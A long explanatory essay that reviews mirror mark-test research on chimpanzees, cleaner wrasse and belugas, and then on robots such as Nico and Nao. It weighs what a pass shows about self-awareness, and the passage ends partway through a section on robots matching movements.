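# Mirror tests in animals and robots, and what a robot's pass shows

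## Gallup's chimpanzees and Heyes's objections

In the mark test, often called the mirror test, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where the animal can see it only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal touches the mark or tries to remove it. The American psychologist Gordon Gallup (1941–2026) introduced the test in 1970 with a study of chimpanzees, and he took a pass as a sign of self-awareness. Psychologists have since given versions of the test to human infants, monkeys, elephants, dolphins, magpies and fish, and several groups of engineers have reported that their robots pass.

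Hardly anyone now doubts that some chimpanzees reach for the mark, but people disagree about what the reaching shows. The disagreement intensified in 2019, when a small fish appeared to pass as well. It matters for robots because a robot's pass can be no stronger as evidence than the inference behind it. That inference has two steps, which people often treat as one.

Gallup first inferred from chimpanzees touching the mark that they were capable of what the British psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls mirror-guided body inspection, which means using a mirror to get information about one's own body. He then inferred from this that they had self-awareness or a concept of self. Heyes objected to both inferences for different reasons, and someone could accept one of her objections and reject the other. The more common term for mirror-guided body inspection is mirror self-recognition, which means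 treating a reflection as an image of one's own body and not as another individual. Heyes thought this term unsatisfactory because an animal might use the information in a mirror without recognising anything.

### The 1970 experiment

Most animals treat their reflection as an unfamiliar member of their own species, and Gallup wondered whether they needed more time with it. He worked with four wild-born chimpanzees at the Delta Regional Primate Research Center, according to *Simian Selves*, a history of the mirror test. As Gallup (1977) described in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, each preadolescent animal sat alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room and faced a full-length mirror for ten days. Nautilus magazine's *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?* gives the daily exposure as eight hours. At first the chimpanzees bobbed, called and threatened. This behavior declined after the second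 or third day, and they began using the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth. They also blew bubbles and made faces in front of it.

Gallup already took this as recognition, but he devised the mark test because he did not expect other people to trust his impressions. After the tenth day he put each chimpanzee under deep anaesthesia, so that it could not notice the painting, and took the mirror away. He then painted one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. He had tested the dye on his own skin some days before and found that it had no smell or feel. The chimpanzees could see the marks only in a mirror. Once they had woken, he counted how often they touched the marks without the mirror, then brought it back and counted again.

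With the mirror present, the chimpanzees touched the marks, or tried to, more than 25 times as often as without it. They reached for the eyebrow over twice as often as for the ear, spent longer looking at the mirror, and several times inspected or sniffed the fingers that had touched a mark, though the dye had long since dried. The increase was so large mainly because they had hardly touched the marks without the mirror. In *On the Columban Simulations*, Epstein (1985) put the absolute rate at a modest one response every 4.5 minutes on average, and added that Gallup seemed to have been the only observer. Epstein was a party to the dispute, because he had trained pigeons to pass a version of the test, and he reported that they responded ten times as often as the chimpanzees.

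Gallup anaesthetised and marked two more chimpanzees in the same way, but these had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another chimpanzee. Gallup concluded that the first four had learned to recognise themselves during their ten days with the mirror.

He also tested rhesus, Java and stumptail macaques, some of which had as long as 21 days with a mirror. None used it to inspect its own body, before the marking or after. A later macaque had more than 2,400 hours of mirror exposure over five months and did no better. This is odd, because monkeys can learn to turn away from a reflected piece of food and towards the real one, and monkeys that ignore a mark on the face will investigate one on the wrist or belly, where they can see it directly. Orang-utans passed in other laboratories, while gorillas mostly failed. Four decades after the first test, Anderson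 and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, still found compelling evidence of self-recognition in most of the great apes but in no monkey.

### What Gallup concluded

In his 1970 paper, Gallup called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form", as quoted in Nautilus. By 1977 he had made the claim conditional, writing that to the extent that self-recognition implies a rudimentary concept of self, humans are not the only species to have one. He defined self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. He distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it, and he thought that only this awareness made it possible to contemplate one's own death.

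For the second step, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito (2002) argue in *The Mirror Test* that an animal without a sense of self could not know whom it was seeing in the mirror. To work out whose image it is, they say, the animal must already have some idea of who it is.

From 1982 Gallup added a larger claim, that self-awareness brings the ability to infer what others think, want and know, which psychologists call theory of mind. He argued that people use knowledge of their own minds as a model for other minds. For example, a person who sees someone carrying a large box towards a door will open the door for them, because they have been stuck at doors themselves. On this view, animals that fail to recognise themselves should also lack deliberate deception, gratitude, grudges, sympathy and empathy, and Gallup and colleagues held that monkeys fit this prediction. They also pointed to children, who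 begin to use a mirror to find a mark on the nose at around 18 months, mostly manage it by two, and only afterwards show signs of taking account of what other people see and feel.

The evidence from children is weak support. Many abilities appear in the second and third years of life, and two that appear in sequence may have nothing else in common. Daniel Povinelli, who trained under Gallup and at first argued on his side, later made this criticism too. He came to think that to pass the test, a chimpanzee need only notice that the body in the mirror looks and moves like its own, and infer that a spot on one might mean a spot on the other.

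### The anaesthetic hypothesis

Heyes set out her objections in a 1994 review of the published mark tests and defended them in several later papers. She argued that nobody had yet shown that chimpanzees can inspect themselves in mirrors, though she expected that somebody eventually would.

Heyes (1995) restated her case against the first step in *Self-recognition in primates*. In every successful mark test, she argued, the researchers had watched the animals first without the mirror and then with it, only a few hours after the anaesthetic. A chimpanzee that is still a little sedated touches its face less than usual. As the drug wears off, its face-touching returns to normal, and some of those touches will land on the marks by chance. The count of mark touches would then rise in the second period even if the animal had learned nothing from the mirror.

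The same hypothesis could also explain the monkeys' results. One pair of researchers had counted 0.3 face touches per five minutes in monkeys and 6.1 in chimpanzees, so a recovering monkey would seldom touch a mark by accident. Gallup's own group, in two separate studies, counted 4.2 in monkeys and 11.6 in chimpanzees, so chimpanzees still touched their faces more often. Heyes (1998) suggested in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that the two control chimpanzees were too busy responding to what they took to be a stranger to groom normally.

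A 25-fold increase seems too large to be explained by a sedative wearing off. Heyes answered that Gallup had published only group totals, so readers could not judge how reliable the effect was or how large it was in any one animal. She added that other laboratories had found much smaller effects. In a 1993 study by Povinelli and colleagues, thirty chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without the mirror and 3.9 times in half an hour with it. When Swartz and Evans tested eleven chimpanzees in 1991, only one touched its marks more with the mirror, and the group average fell slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9. Gradual recovery from the sedative could easily produce differences of this size.

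But the average of 3.9 has a standard deviation of 8.0, so a few animals must have done most of the touching. *Primate theory of mind is a Turing test* (Mitchell and Anderson, 1998) separates the chimpanzees that passed from the rest. The ten that Povinelli's group had classed as passing touched the mark an average of 11.2 times with the mirror and 1.6 times without it. Of the other twenty, eighteen never touched it in front of the mirror, although twelve of the twenty had touched it in the earlier half hour. The only chimpanzee that passed in Swartz and Evans's study passed all three of its trials, touching the mark 10 to 23 times per trial while looking at itself, compared with 1 to 7 times in the control periods.

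Sorting animals by their results and then comparing those results will exaggerate any difference, so the contrast between 11.2 and 1.6 is weaker evidence than it looks. Sorting does not affect the finding that eighteen animals, more than half the group, never touched the mark during the period when, on the anaesthetic hypothesis, they should have been livelier. Heyes could say that the mirror distracted them, as she said of the control chimpanzees. But the mirror would then have to suppress touching in most of the group while the fading drug raised it several-fold in the rest, and the hypothesis would no longer be simple.

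In *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup and colleagues (1995) first tried to answer Heyes with existing data. They called her critique "without merit" and cited animals that had passed without anaesthetic, including a two-year-old chimpanzee named Barash. Two researchers had restrained Barash and wiped one ear with dye in a solvent. They wiped the other with the solvent alone as a sham mark, an invisible mark that controls for the feel of being marked. Heyes agreed that the design was good, but the published report gave no counts, only the statement that the results were positive. In the other cases, the animals could have felt or smelled the marking, or seen pigment on their fingers after a chance touch. Gallup's group also showed that a chimpanzee named Megan had touched her marked eyebrow and ear more than the unmarked ones. Heyes replied that nobody had made the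 same comparison without the mirror, so Megan might have had an itch or a habit of touching that side.

Heyes's own proposal combines these pieces. Each chimpanzee would spend several days with a large mirror, then be anaesthetised and marked with dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. Some hours later, a camera would record the chimpanzee for 30 minutes without the mirror and 30 minutes with it. No person would be present, so nobody could accidentally reward the right movements. People scoring the tape, ideally unable to tell which features were dyed, would count touches to the marked features and to the matching unmarked ones, both with and without the mirror. If the chimpanzee can see the marks in the mirror, it should touch the marked features more than the unmarked ones when the mirror is there but not when it is absent, a pattern that drowsiness, itching and habit would not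 explain.

### The reply of 1997

Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997), in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, compared how often and for how long chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow and ear with how often and for how long they touched the unmarked ones. According to a summary by Gallup and colleagues five years later, the animals touched the marked features almost exclusively, and only when they saw themselves in the mirror. Their interest in the marks also peaked as soon as the mirror appeared and then dropped, whereas a slow recovery from the drug should have produced a slow rise.

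The comparison of sides is the better of these two arguments. Heyes had already observed that an early burst of touching might come from the excitement of getting the mirror back. Excitement and recovery from the anaesthetic both make a chimpanzee touch itself more, but neither would make it favour one eyebrow over the other. Heyes had said that a preference for the marked side that depends on the mirror would give reason to believe that chimpanzees can detect marks with a mirror. Such a preference also leaves very little for the anaesthetic hypothesis to explain. It does not by itself rule out unwitting cues from people in the room or expectations in the scorers, the two risks that led her to demand empty rooms and blind scoring.

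Heyes expressed surprise in 1998 that nobody had carried out the decisive procedure. Her article appeared only months after the reply, and she may have finished it too early to take the reply into account. De Veer and van den Bos, who were not part of the dispute, concluded in *A critical review of methodology and interpretation of mirror self-recognition research* (1999) that exploring one's body in a mirror does provide evidence of self-recognition, though the differences between species and between individuals remained unclear.

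Later researchers have included the controls from the start. In *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie*, Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) gave each bird either a coloured mark or a black sham mark that was barely visible on its black throat feathers, and put either a mirror or a plain plate of the same size in front of it. They tested every bird twice in each of the four combinations. A bird could see something unusual about itself only when it had a coloured mark and a mirror.

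The first step therefore looks sound for some chimpanzees, but not all, since two thirds of Povinelli's thirty did not pass the mirror test.

### Whether inspection requires a self

Heyes had argued from the beginning that even a perfect demonstration of mirror-guided body inspection would not show that an animal has a concept of self. To use a mirror on its own body, an animal must be able to tell signals produced by its own body and movements apart from other signals. Otherwise it could never learn that events in the mirror go along with events in its body. Heyes was willing to call this ability, loosely, a "body concept", but an animal needs the same ability to move about without colliding with things. If using a mirror proved that a chimpanzee had a concept of self, walking round a tree would prove it too, and nearly every animal that moves would have one.

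Mitchell and Anderson objected that, on Heyes's account, every animal with eyes should pass. They pointed out that human infants can separate their own bodily signals from outside ones by five months, yet show no self-recognition until 10 to 19 months later. The objection misses her claim. Heyes (1996), in *Self-recognition in primates*, had already answered an earlier version of it by distinguishing all the knowledge the task requires from the self-knowledge it requires. The animal needs to know only one thing about itself, that its body is distinct from the rest of the world. It may also need other skills, which an infant or a monkey may lack.

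She suggested that the most important of these skills is using "novel, displaced visual feedback" to guide action. The animal sees the effects of its movements in an unusual place and uses what it sees to guide them, much as a person moves a cursor by watching a screen. She wrote that it could do this "without having any thoughts about why that information is available or useful".

Alexandria Boyle, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that monkeys pose a difficulty for this view. She agrees with Heyes, against Gallup, that the test doesn't require thoughts about one's own mind, let alone a sense of oneself as a mind that persists through time, because a mark on the face is a fact about a body. But monkeys can track cursors. Japanese macaques have also learned to guide a hand to a target when they could see the hand only in a mirror, yet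 they kept failing tests of self-recognition. They have displaced feedback, some grasp of mirrors, and a view of much of their own bodies, so they must lack something else that the test requires.

Boyle's candidate is the capacity for a thought like "that's me". Most thoughts about oneself do not require one to pick oneself out. Someone who feels hungry, for example, cannot sensibly wonder who is hungry. But someone who sees an angry face on a live video feed and decides that it is their own has made an identification, and could have got the wrong person. Boyle's example is Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows the tracks of a "woozle" round a thicket until he learns that he has been making them himself. Pooh knew where his feet were all along, but he had not identified himself as the one leaving the tracks. Boyle calls this ability to think of oneself as one object among others in the world "objective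 self-awareness". It is more than knowledge of one's body and much less than Gallup's self-concept, though it might be a step towards planning and understanding other minds.

This counts against displaced feedback as a complete explanation of why apes pass and monkeys fail, but Heyes offered it only as an early stage of the inquiry and left open why species differ. Boyle also assumes that the apes that pass have recognised themselves, and then asks what recognition takes. Boyle concedes that an animal might touch its own mark after thinking only that the other animal has one and perhaps it does too, and relies on the tooth-picking and face-making to establish that some apes do better than that. Yet an animal that merely used the image to guide its movements could pick its teeth in front of a mirror just as well. To conclude that the apes think "that's me", one has to suppose that the monkeys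 fail because they lack that thought, when Heyes had listed several other possible causes, such as a failure to notice that the image moves when they do.

So the case for objective self-awareness is an inference from which animals pass and which fail. Boyle admits that this division may change, since one laboratory has reported that macaques pass after long training, and suggests that the training might instil the missing capacity. A fish that passes would be harder to explain this way.

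## The cleaner wrasse and the dispute over its pass

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a reef fish a few centimetres long that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) reported in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* that some cleaner wrasse pass the mark test. Masanori Kohda's group at Osaka City University chose the species because it feeds by spotting small blemishes on skin. It has no hands, but like many fish it rubs itself against rocks or sand to remove an irritant, and the researchers could watch for that. Failure would also be easy to recognise. A cleaner wrasse bites parasites it sees on other fish, so one that took its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror.

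### The 2019 experiment

Kohda's group kept ten wild-caught fish in separate tanks, each with a covered mirror along one wall. When they uncovered the mirrors, seven of the ten attacked their reflections mouth to mouth, but the fighting died out within a week. On days three and four the same seven made odd, quick movements in front of the mirror about 36 times an hour. Some dashed along it, and one approached it upside down. Each fish favoured one or two such movements, and fish that saw a real wrasse through clear glass made none. The group thought these movements met the criteria for contingency testing, which means moving in unusual ways, apparently to check whether the reflection does the same. From about day five the fish spent more time close to the mirror without fighting it. Researchers had described the same three phases in chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins.

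The researchers then anaesthetised the fish at night and injected a spot of rubbery plastic, one millimetre by two, just under the skin. Four fish got it on the throat and four on the side of the head. Each fish went through four conditions in the same order: a mirror and no mark, a mirror and a transparent sham mark, a brown mark with the mirror covered, and a brown mark with the mirror uncovered.

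Three of the four throat-marked fish scraped their throats on the floor of the tank or the rock in it. They did so 15, 16 and 6 times, all in the last condition. The group did not count face scraping, although all four head-marked fish scraped the marked area more in that condition. Three of these four had also scraped their faces before they had a coloured mark, and observers found it hard to tell a face scrape from the ordinary rubbing of the flanks. Leaving these fish out was prudent, but the claim then rested on three animals.

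Of the three fish that scraped, the one that scraped most is not among the seven that the paper lists as making odd movements. It must therefore be one of the remaining three fish in the study, which the researchers had judged to have failed the earlier phases. Yet they also wrote that all three fish that scraped had gone through every phase. If a fish can scrape the most without making the odd movements, which were interpreted as contingency testing, those movements are poor evidence that the fish were working out what a mirror does.

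### One standard for every species

Kohda and colleagues offered readers three positions. The first is that the fish failed the test, because their scraping was not directed at their own bodies. The second is that the fish passed and are therefore self-aware, as Gallup holds of anything that passes. The third, which Kohda and colleagues took, is that the fish passed but that passing does not show self-awareness. On their view, the fish perceives the reflection as its own body and uses it to inspect itself, without being self-aware or having any idea of other minds. Alex Jordan, one of the group, said in Quanta Magazine's *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* that "the mirror test is probably not testing for self-awareness".

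They defended this by appealing to consistency. Other researchers had accepted scraping as self-directed when dolphins did it, so anyone who rejects it in a wrasse needs a reason other than that the animal is a fish. Similarly, if a pass shows self-awareness in a chimpanzee, it shows self-awareness in a wrasse. They called it "logically untenable and taxonomically chauvinistic" to interpret the same result in the same test differently for different species.

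This argument is correct but incomplete. How strongly a result supports a conclusion depends on what else could have produced it, and that can differ between species even if nobody is biased. Chimpanzees have no special interest in red dye on an eyebrow, whereas a cleaner wrasse spends its days looking for small dark spots. The case for chimpanzees also includes the tooth-picking and face-making that Gallup saw before he marked any of them, and the fish did nothing so easy to interpret. The argument does require critics to offer a testable alternative explanation for the scraping, and both Gallup and the primatologist Frans de Waal did.

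### A parasite on another fish

Gallup reviewed the paper before publication and signed his reviews, which Jordan called "violently anti". The group needed more than three years to get it published. Gallup objected in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* that the researchers had designed the brown marks to look like parasites, with which wrasses have a "hardwired preoccupation". He suggested that each fish may have taken its reflection for another fish and was motioning to that fish to get rid of its parasite. He bet that a conspicuous mark that did not look like a parasite would have produced none of the results.

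In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues injected six new fish with blue, green and brown marks in turn. All six scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, and none scraped at blue or green. Kohda's group concluded that wrasse ignore marks that mean nothing to them, and that other animals may fail the test for the same reason. Gallup could equally conclude that the sight of what looks like a parasite triggers the scraping. Both sides expect this result, so it cannot settle their dispute.

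Another experiment in the same paper bears directly on the idea that scraping is a signal. The researchers took six fish that had already passed, gave them all brown throat marks, and housed them in pairs in adjacent tanks separated by clear glass, so each fish had a real neighbour with what looked like a parasite on its throat. If scraping were a signal to such a neighbour, we would expect these fish to scrape, but none of the six did in two hours. They may have seen less of the mark than fish facing a mirror, because a neighbour shows its throat only when it happens to rear up against the glass, while a reflection shows it whenever the subject rears up. Even so, it would be odd for fish to signal to reflections and never to other fish.

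The group also moved the mirror, because two macaques that were used to a mirror had become aggressive again when it was moved to another side of their cage. Six wrasses already used to the mirror stayed calm when the group moved it to the other end. The group acknowledged that this does not show self-recognition, since a fish might take its reflection for another fish, get used to that particular fish, and stay calm wherever that fish appeared.

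Gallup's point about the marks therefore holds up better than his explanation of the scraping. So far, the wrasse has passed with only one kind of mark, which matters to it for other reasons.

### A mark the fish can feel

The journal published the 2019 paper with a note that expert reviews had been both positive and negative, and with a commentary by its academic editor. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) objected that an injection under the skin probably hurts or at least irritates. The transparent sham mark showed that the feeling alone does not make a fish scrape, but not what happens when a fish feels and sees something at once. In monkeys, the combination matters. Rhesus macaques fail the ordinary test, but some with surgical implants in their heads have used a mirror to groom around the implants. De Waal called a test with a mark the animal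 can both see and feel a felt mark test, and he placed the wrasse at the level of monkeys, below apes. Kohda's group had already conceded that they could not exclude this.

De Waal also wanted to stop treating self-awareness as something an animal either has or lacks. He argued that every animal needs some concept of itself. A monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will carry its weight before landing on it. He pointed to capuchin monkeys, which fail the mark test but do not treat their reflection as a stranger. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey. He suggested that self-awareness might build up in layers, with apes at the top and macaques, and perhaps cleaner wrasses, somewhere in the middle. On this view, pain or training could bring an animal in the middle close to passing.

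In the 2022 paper, the researchers first tested whether irritation from the mark could explain the scraping. They injected six new fish about three millimetres deep, instead of the usual depth of less than one. These fish scraped their throats about as often without a mirror (2.5 times an hour) as with one (2.75 times). Another 14 fish with the usual shallow marks never scraped without a mirror, but all 14 scraped with one when the mark was brown. So the shallow mark does not seem to itch enough to cause scraping by itself.

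De Waal's objection assumes only that the fish has a faint sensation, which becomes important once it sees a spot. The blue and green marks are a better reply to this, because they presumably felt the same as the brown ones and the fish could see them, yet the fish did not react. The marked neighbours are also a reply, since each fish had a mark in its own throat and could see a parasite-like spot on its neighbour's.

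*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment that removed the physical sensation of a mark. Eight unmarked fish each saw a still photograph of themselves with a brown spot added to the throat, and six scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a fish it knew. The fish had no mark to feel, so the scraping does not depend on irritation. The result is also evidence against signalling, because a fish should also signal to a familiar fish that appears to have a parasite.

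The six fish scraped only 22 times in all, though, and one of them accounted for 14. Three scraped just once. A single scrape is some evidence in a species that so rarely scrapes its throat, but repeated scraping would be more convincing. De Waal also objected that scraping is a stereotyped action many fish perform anyway, and that objection still stands. He thought the most compelling evidence would be behavior that an animal never shows without a mirror.

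### Faces, sizes and private self-awareness

A fish might pass the mirror test by matching the movements it feels to those it sees in its reflection. Still photographs remove that cue. Before they had seen a mirror, ten fish attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they attacked their own photograph 1.4 times on average and a stranger's 20.2 times. When heads and bodies were swapped in the photographs, the fish rarely attacked their own face on a stranger's body (2.1 attacks) but often attacked a stranger's face on their own body (19.0).

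To test whether the fish had merely grown used to the face in the mirror, as they might to a neighbour's, the group showed eight fish photographs of themselves, a familiar neighbour and a stranger. On average, the fish attacked their own photograph 1.5 times, the neighbour's 9.1 times and the stranger's 17.5 times, so they did not treat their own face like that of an ordinary neighbour. Their own face might still have been the most familiar, after days beside a mirror the size of a tank wall. But familiarity would not explain why a spot on the throat below that face made them scrape their own throats.

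*Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the fish also learn how big they are. Large wrasses usually beat small ones, so size is worth knowing before a fight. The researchers showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10% larger than the subject, the same size, or 10% smaller. Eight of the fish then lived with a mirror for a week, seven controls lived without one, and all 15 saw a second set of photographs. The controls remained aggressive throughout. The mirror group, which had threatened all three sizes alike, now threatened the larger and equal strangers less than the smaller ones. A partition kept these fish from seeing the photograph and the mirror together, and they swam between the two most often when the stranger was larger.

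Neither parasites nor irritation can explain this, because the measurements did not involve marks. But the difference between the groups allows another explanation. The seven control fish spent the week with no opponent, while the other eight began theirs facing an opponent exactly their own size that never gave way. That experience might make a fish more careful with opponents its own size or larger, even if it never learned that the reflection was its own. The trips to the mirror are harder to explain this way, and they look like the best evidence so far that a wrasse uses a mirror to find out about its own body.

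Kohda's group also argued that the fish have private self-awareness, which is attention to one's own mental states, as distinct from public self-awareness, which is attention to one's visible features and behavior. They reasoned that a fish that recognises itself in a still photograph must have a mental image of its face. In *Self-awareness in fish?*, Alain Morin (2023) replied that the group had no direct evidence of such an image, and that they had ruled out one other mechanism, movement matching, and assumed that only imagery remained. Morin added that even if the fish do have an image, it would be one tiny aspect of private self-awareness.

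Morin's objection still holds. Cleaner wrasses can tell other individuals apart by their faces, and nobody infers from this that they are attending to their own minds. To pass the photograph tests, a wrasse may only need to store one more face and connect it with its own body. That is still a substantial ability, but it is closer to Boyle's "that's me" than to Gallup's self-concept.

### Fish marked before they saw a mirror

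Gallup's two chimpanzees with no mirror experience ignored the dye, and he and a colleague later made it a general requirement that an animal new to mirrors should not pass at once. In 2022 Kohda's group tested nine wrasses new to mirrors. Five scraped their throats within two hours, though the nine scraped much less often than experienced fish (0.44 times an hour against 2.36). The group expected sceptics to count this against self-recognition, and said the data could support either side.

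Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked another nine fish before they had seen a mirror, filmed them for longer, and treated a similar result as a discovery. Seven first attacked the reflection, for between half a minute and 31 minutes. All nine then spent time approaching the mirror, gazing at it and leaning or lining up with it. Six scraped their throats within two hours of the mirror's appearance, the earliest after about 30 minutes. The first scrape always came after the last of the gazing movements, with a median gap of about ten minutes and a maximum of 54.7 minutes. The paper gives the shortest gap as 15 seconds in one place and 2.0 minutes in another.

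Sogawa and colleagues argued that associative learning could not work so quickly, and that the fish must therefore have been self-aware before they saw a mirror. But they did not measure how long such learning takes, and in half an hour beside a mirror that fills one wall, a fish has many chances to notice that the image moves with it. A fast pass fits equally well with the modest "body concept" that Heyes attributed to nearly every moving animal.

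The controls are also weakest here. The study had no sham mark of its own and relied on the sham marks in the earlier papers, and the group had shown marked neighbours only to fish that had already passed the mirror test. Nobody has shown that a wrasse new to mirrors would ignore a parasite on another fish's throat. However, no fish scraped until it had stopped fighting its reflection, which supports the authors' case.

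The film also changed how the group understood their first experiment. The dashing and other odd swimming, which they had called contingency testing in 2019, appeared from the second day after the first scrape. If the fish already knew whose reflection it was, they could hardly have been using these movements to find out. Sogawa and colleagues now call the movements exploration of the mirror and regard the earlier gazing as the real contingency testing. De Waal had thought the original interpretation speculative, and the group now doubts it too. They also saw three fish carry bits of shrimp upwards, drop them beside the mirror and follow them down, touching the glass. This is closer to the unusual behavior that De Waal had asked for, although it involves shrimp and not the fish's own body.

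### One laboratory in Osaka

By late 2025 the group was much less cautious than it had been in 2019. In their review *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) argued that cleaner wrasses have private self-awareness and that vertebrates may have inherited it from a common ancestor of fish and mammals. They rejected de Waal's levels because they saw no reason for a small-brained fish to rank above most mammals. They thought many of the animals that fail the test are false negatives, self-aware but uninterested in the mark.

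The blue and green marks show that false negatives can happen, since the same six fish would have failed if the researchers had used only those colors. But even if a failure is weak evidence against self-awareness, it is not evidence for it. The case that nearly all vertebrates are self-aware therefore depends on the few species that pass, and for fish, on one group's experiments.

Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, held that only humans and some great apes had given convincing evidence of self-recognition. According to the 2022 wrasse paper, they asked for repeated positive results, ideally from different laboratories, for a reasonable number of passing animals, and for experiments that exclude other explanations. Kohda's group has done much to meet the last two demands and counts 37 passes among 38 fish in its standard tests. It cannot meet the first demand alone.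 New students ran the 2022 replication, but in the same laboratory, and Kohda checked their counts of scrapes. All five experimental papers come from Osaka and include Kohda as an author, and no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat. Independent repeats matter because they can fail to confirm a result, as when Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition.

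Elsewhere, positive results still come from very few animals. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed 2001 recordings of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales took little interest in the mirror. The researchers marked the other two, Natasha and her daughter Maris, with black lipstick, and counted a pass if the whale repeatedly turned the marked spot towards the mirror. Maris failed all 15 of her tests. Natasha passed one of her 13 analysable tests, the third, in which she kept the marked side towards the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds she spent there. Mildener and colleagues note that chimpanzees often lose interest after their first mark test. That might explain Natasha's later failures, but she had also failed the first two tests.

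## Robots before the mirror and how they were built to pass

Researchers have to guess from behavior what a whale or fish already knows or can do when it faces a mirror, but a robot's builders can list what they put in. So for each robot we can ask what it did, what its builders supplied beforehand, and whether it took a mark test, which most of these robots never did.

### Qbo and Nico

In 2011 the Spanish company TheCorpora showed its small wheeled robot Qbo naming its own reflection. A person had first taught Qbo to attach the name to the image, as one might teach it the name of a toy. No one put a mark on Qbo for the demonstration, and a robot can name an image without connecting it to its own body.

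In 2012, Justin Hart and Brian Scassellati had Nico, a humanoid robot they built at Yale, learn how the positions of its arm relate to what its cameras see. Nico then watched its hand in several poses in a mirror and calculated the mirror's viewpoint, as if another camera were behind the glass. From that viewpoint, it could work out where things were in real space. Hart and Scassellati supplied the geometry of cameras and mirrors.

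Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* presented this as part of an attempt at "a classic trial of self-awareness". Nico had not passed a mark test. Its behaviour was closer to the mirror-guided reaching of the Japanese macaques, which had not passed the test either.

### The Nao that reached for a mark

In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) came much closer to Gallup's procedure. They stuck post-it notes on the face of a Nao, a small commercial humanoid, and the robot reached for the notes in front of a mirror. They also stated clearly which parts of the task they had done for the robot.

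Hoffmann and colleagues started from a model of what any subject, whether child, animal or robot, must do to pass. Robert Mitchell, who had joined Anderson in arguing against Heyes, had earlier named abilities that might produce a pass, such as matching the felt position of one's body to the sight of it. The model is instead a sequence of steps. First, the subject works out that the figure in the mirror is itself, because it looks right, because it moves when the subject moves, or both. Next, it notices something on the face that does not belong there. Last, it reaches for the spot, either by planning the whole reach in advance or by watching its hand in the mirror and steering. To plan the reach, it must convert a place in the mirror image into a place on its own body, and how animals do this is an open question.

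The first step is for the robot to identify itself in the mirror. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the Nao could already do this and modelled only what comes after.

**Learning the face.** The robot stood at a fixed distance from the mirror and turned its head slightly while its camera recorded the reflection. The researchers collected 1,300 such images in a simulator, where the head turned by up to five degrees each way, and 800 with the first physical robot. A neural network learned to produce the image of the face for a given pair of head angles. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, predicted the face about equally well.

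**Detecting the mark.** The network had learned from unmarked faces, so it predicted an unmarked face, and a mark appeared as prediction error. Raw error is a poor guide, though, because eyes, mouth and glints of light are hard to predict even on a clean face. For each pixel, the researchers therefore calculated the average error μ on ordinary images and the variance σ² of that error. They scored each pixel of a new image as

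(|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

where I is the brightness that the camera records and Î is the brightness that the network predicts. A pixel that is always hard to predict has a large σ², so it needs a much larger error to stand out. The program discarded very small patches of high-scoring pixels and took the most salient remaining patch as the mark.

To reach for the mark, the robot used a second, very small network that converted the mark's position in the camera image into five joint angles, two for the head and three for the left arm. To train it, the researchers moved the robot's head and arm by hand until the arm was close to the mark, recorded the joint angles, and repeated this for marks elsewhere on the face. The robot thus learned from examples of the correct answer and never worked out where on its own head the mark was.

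The researchers reported limited data on how well the method worked. In simulation, they added square marks of random colour and position to the test images and measured how well the detected patch overlapped the mark. Both networks levelled off at a similar accuracy within 20 passes through the training data. Without the variance weighting, the program picked out many other parts of the face. The researchers gave no success rate for the physical robots, only three example trials with each of two Naos. The second Nao had different covers and a pressure-sensitive skin on its face, and they had to repeat the training for it.

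Its developers say the Nao passes "albeit side-stepping some of the components needed by engineering them". Those components are major ones. The second network maps a place in the image directly to a set of joint angles, so moving the mirror would presumably send the hand to the wrong spot. The program also doesn't check whose face is in view, so a matching Nao behind clear glass, with a note on its forehead, should trigger the same reach. Wrasses did not scrape themselves when Kohda's group put them in a similar position.

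The model is still useful to researchers who study animals because it separates things that a count of touches lumps together. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest recording whether the subject looks at the mark or at its own hand, whether it reaches for the wrong side of its face, and whether it uses touch to correct a near miss. They also suggest using distorting mirrors to test whether the subject uses the reflection to guide its hand.

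### Matching movements

Other groups have worked on the step that the Nao skipped. *Brain-Cog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which three identical-looking robots simultaneously move their arms at random in front of one mirror. Each robot has to pick out its own reflection by movement alone.

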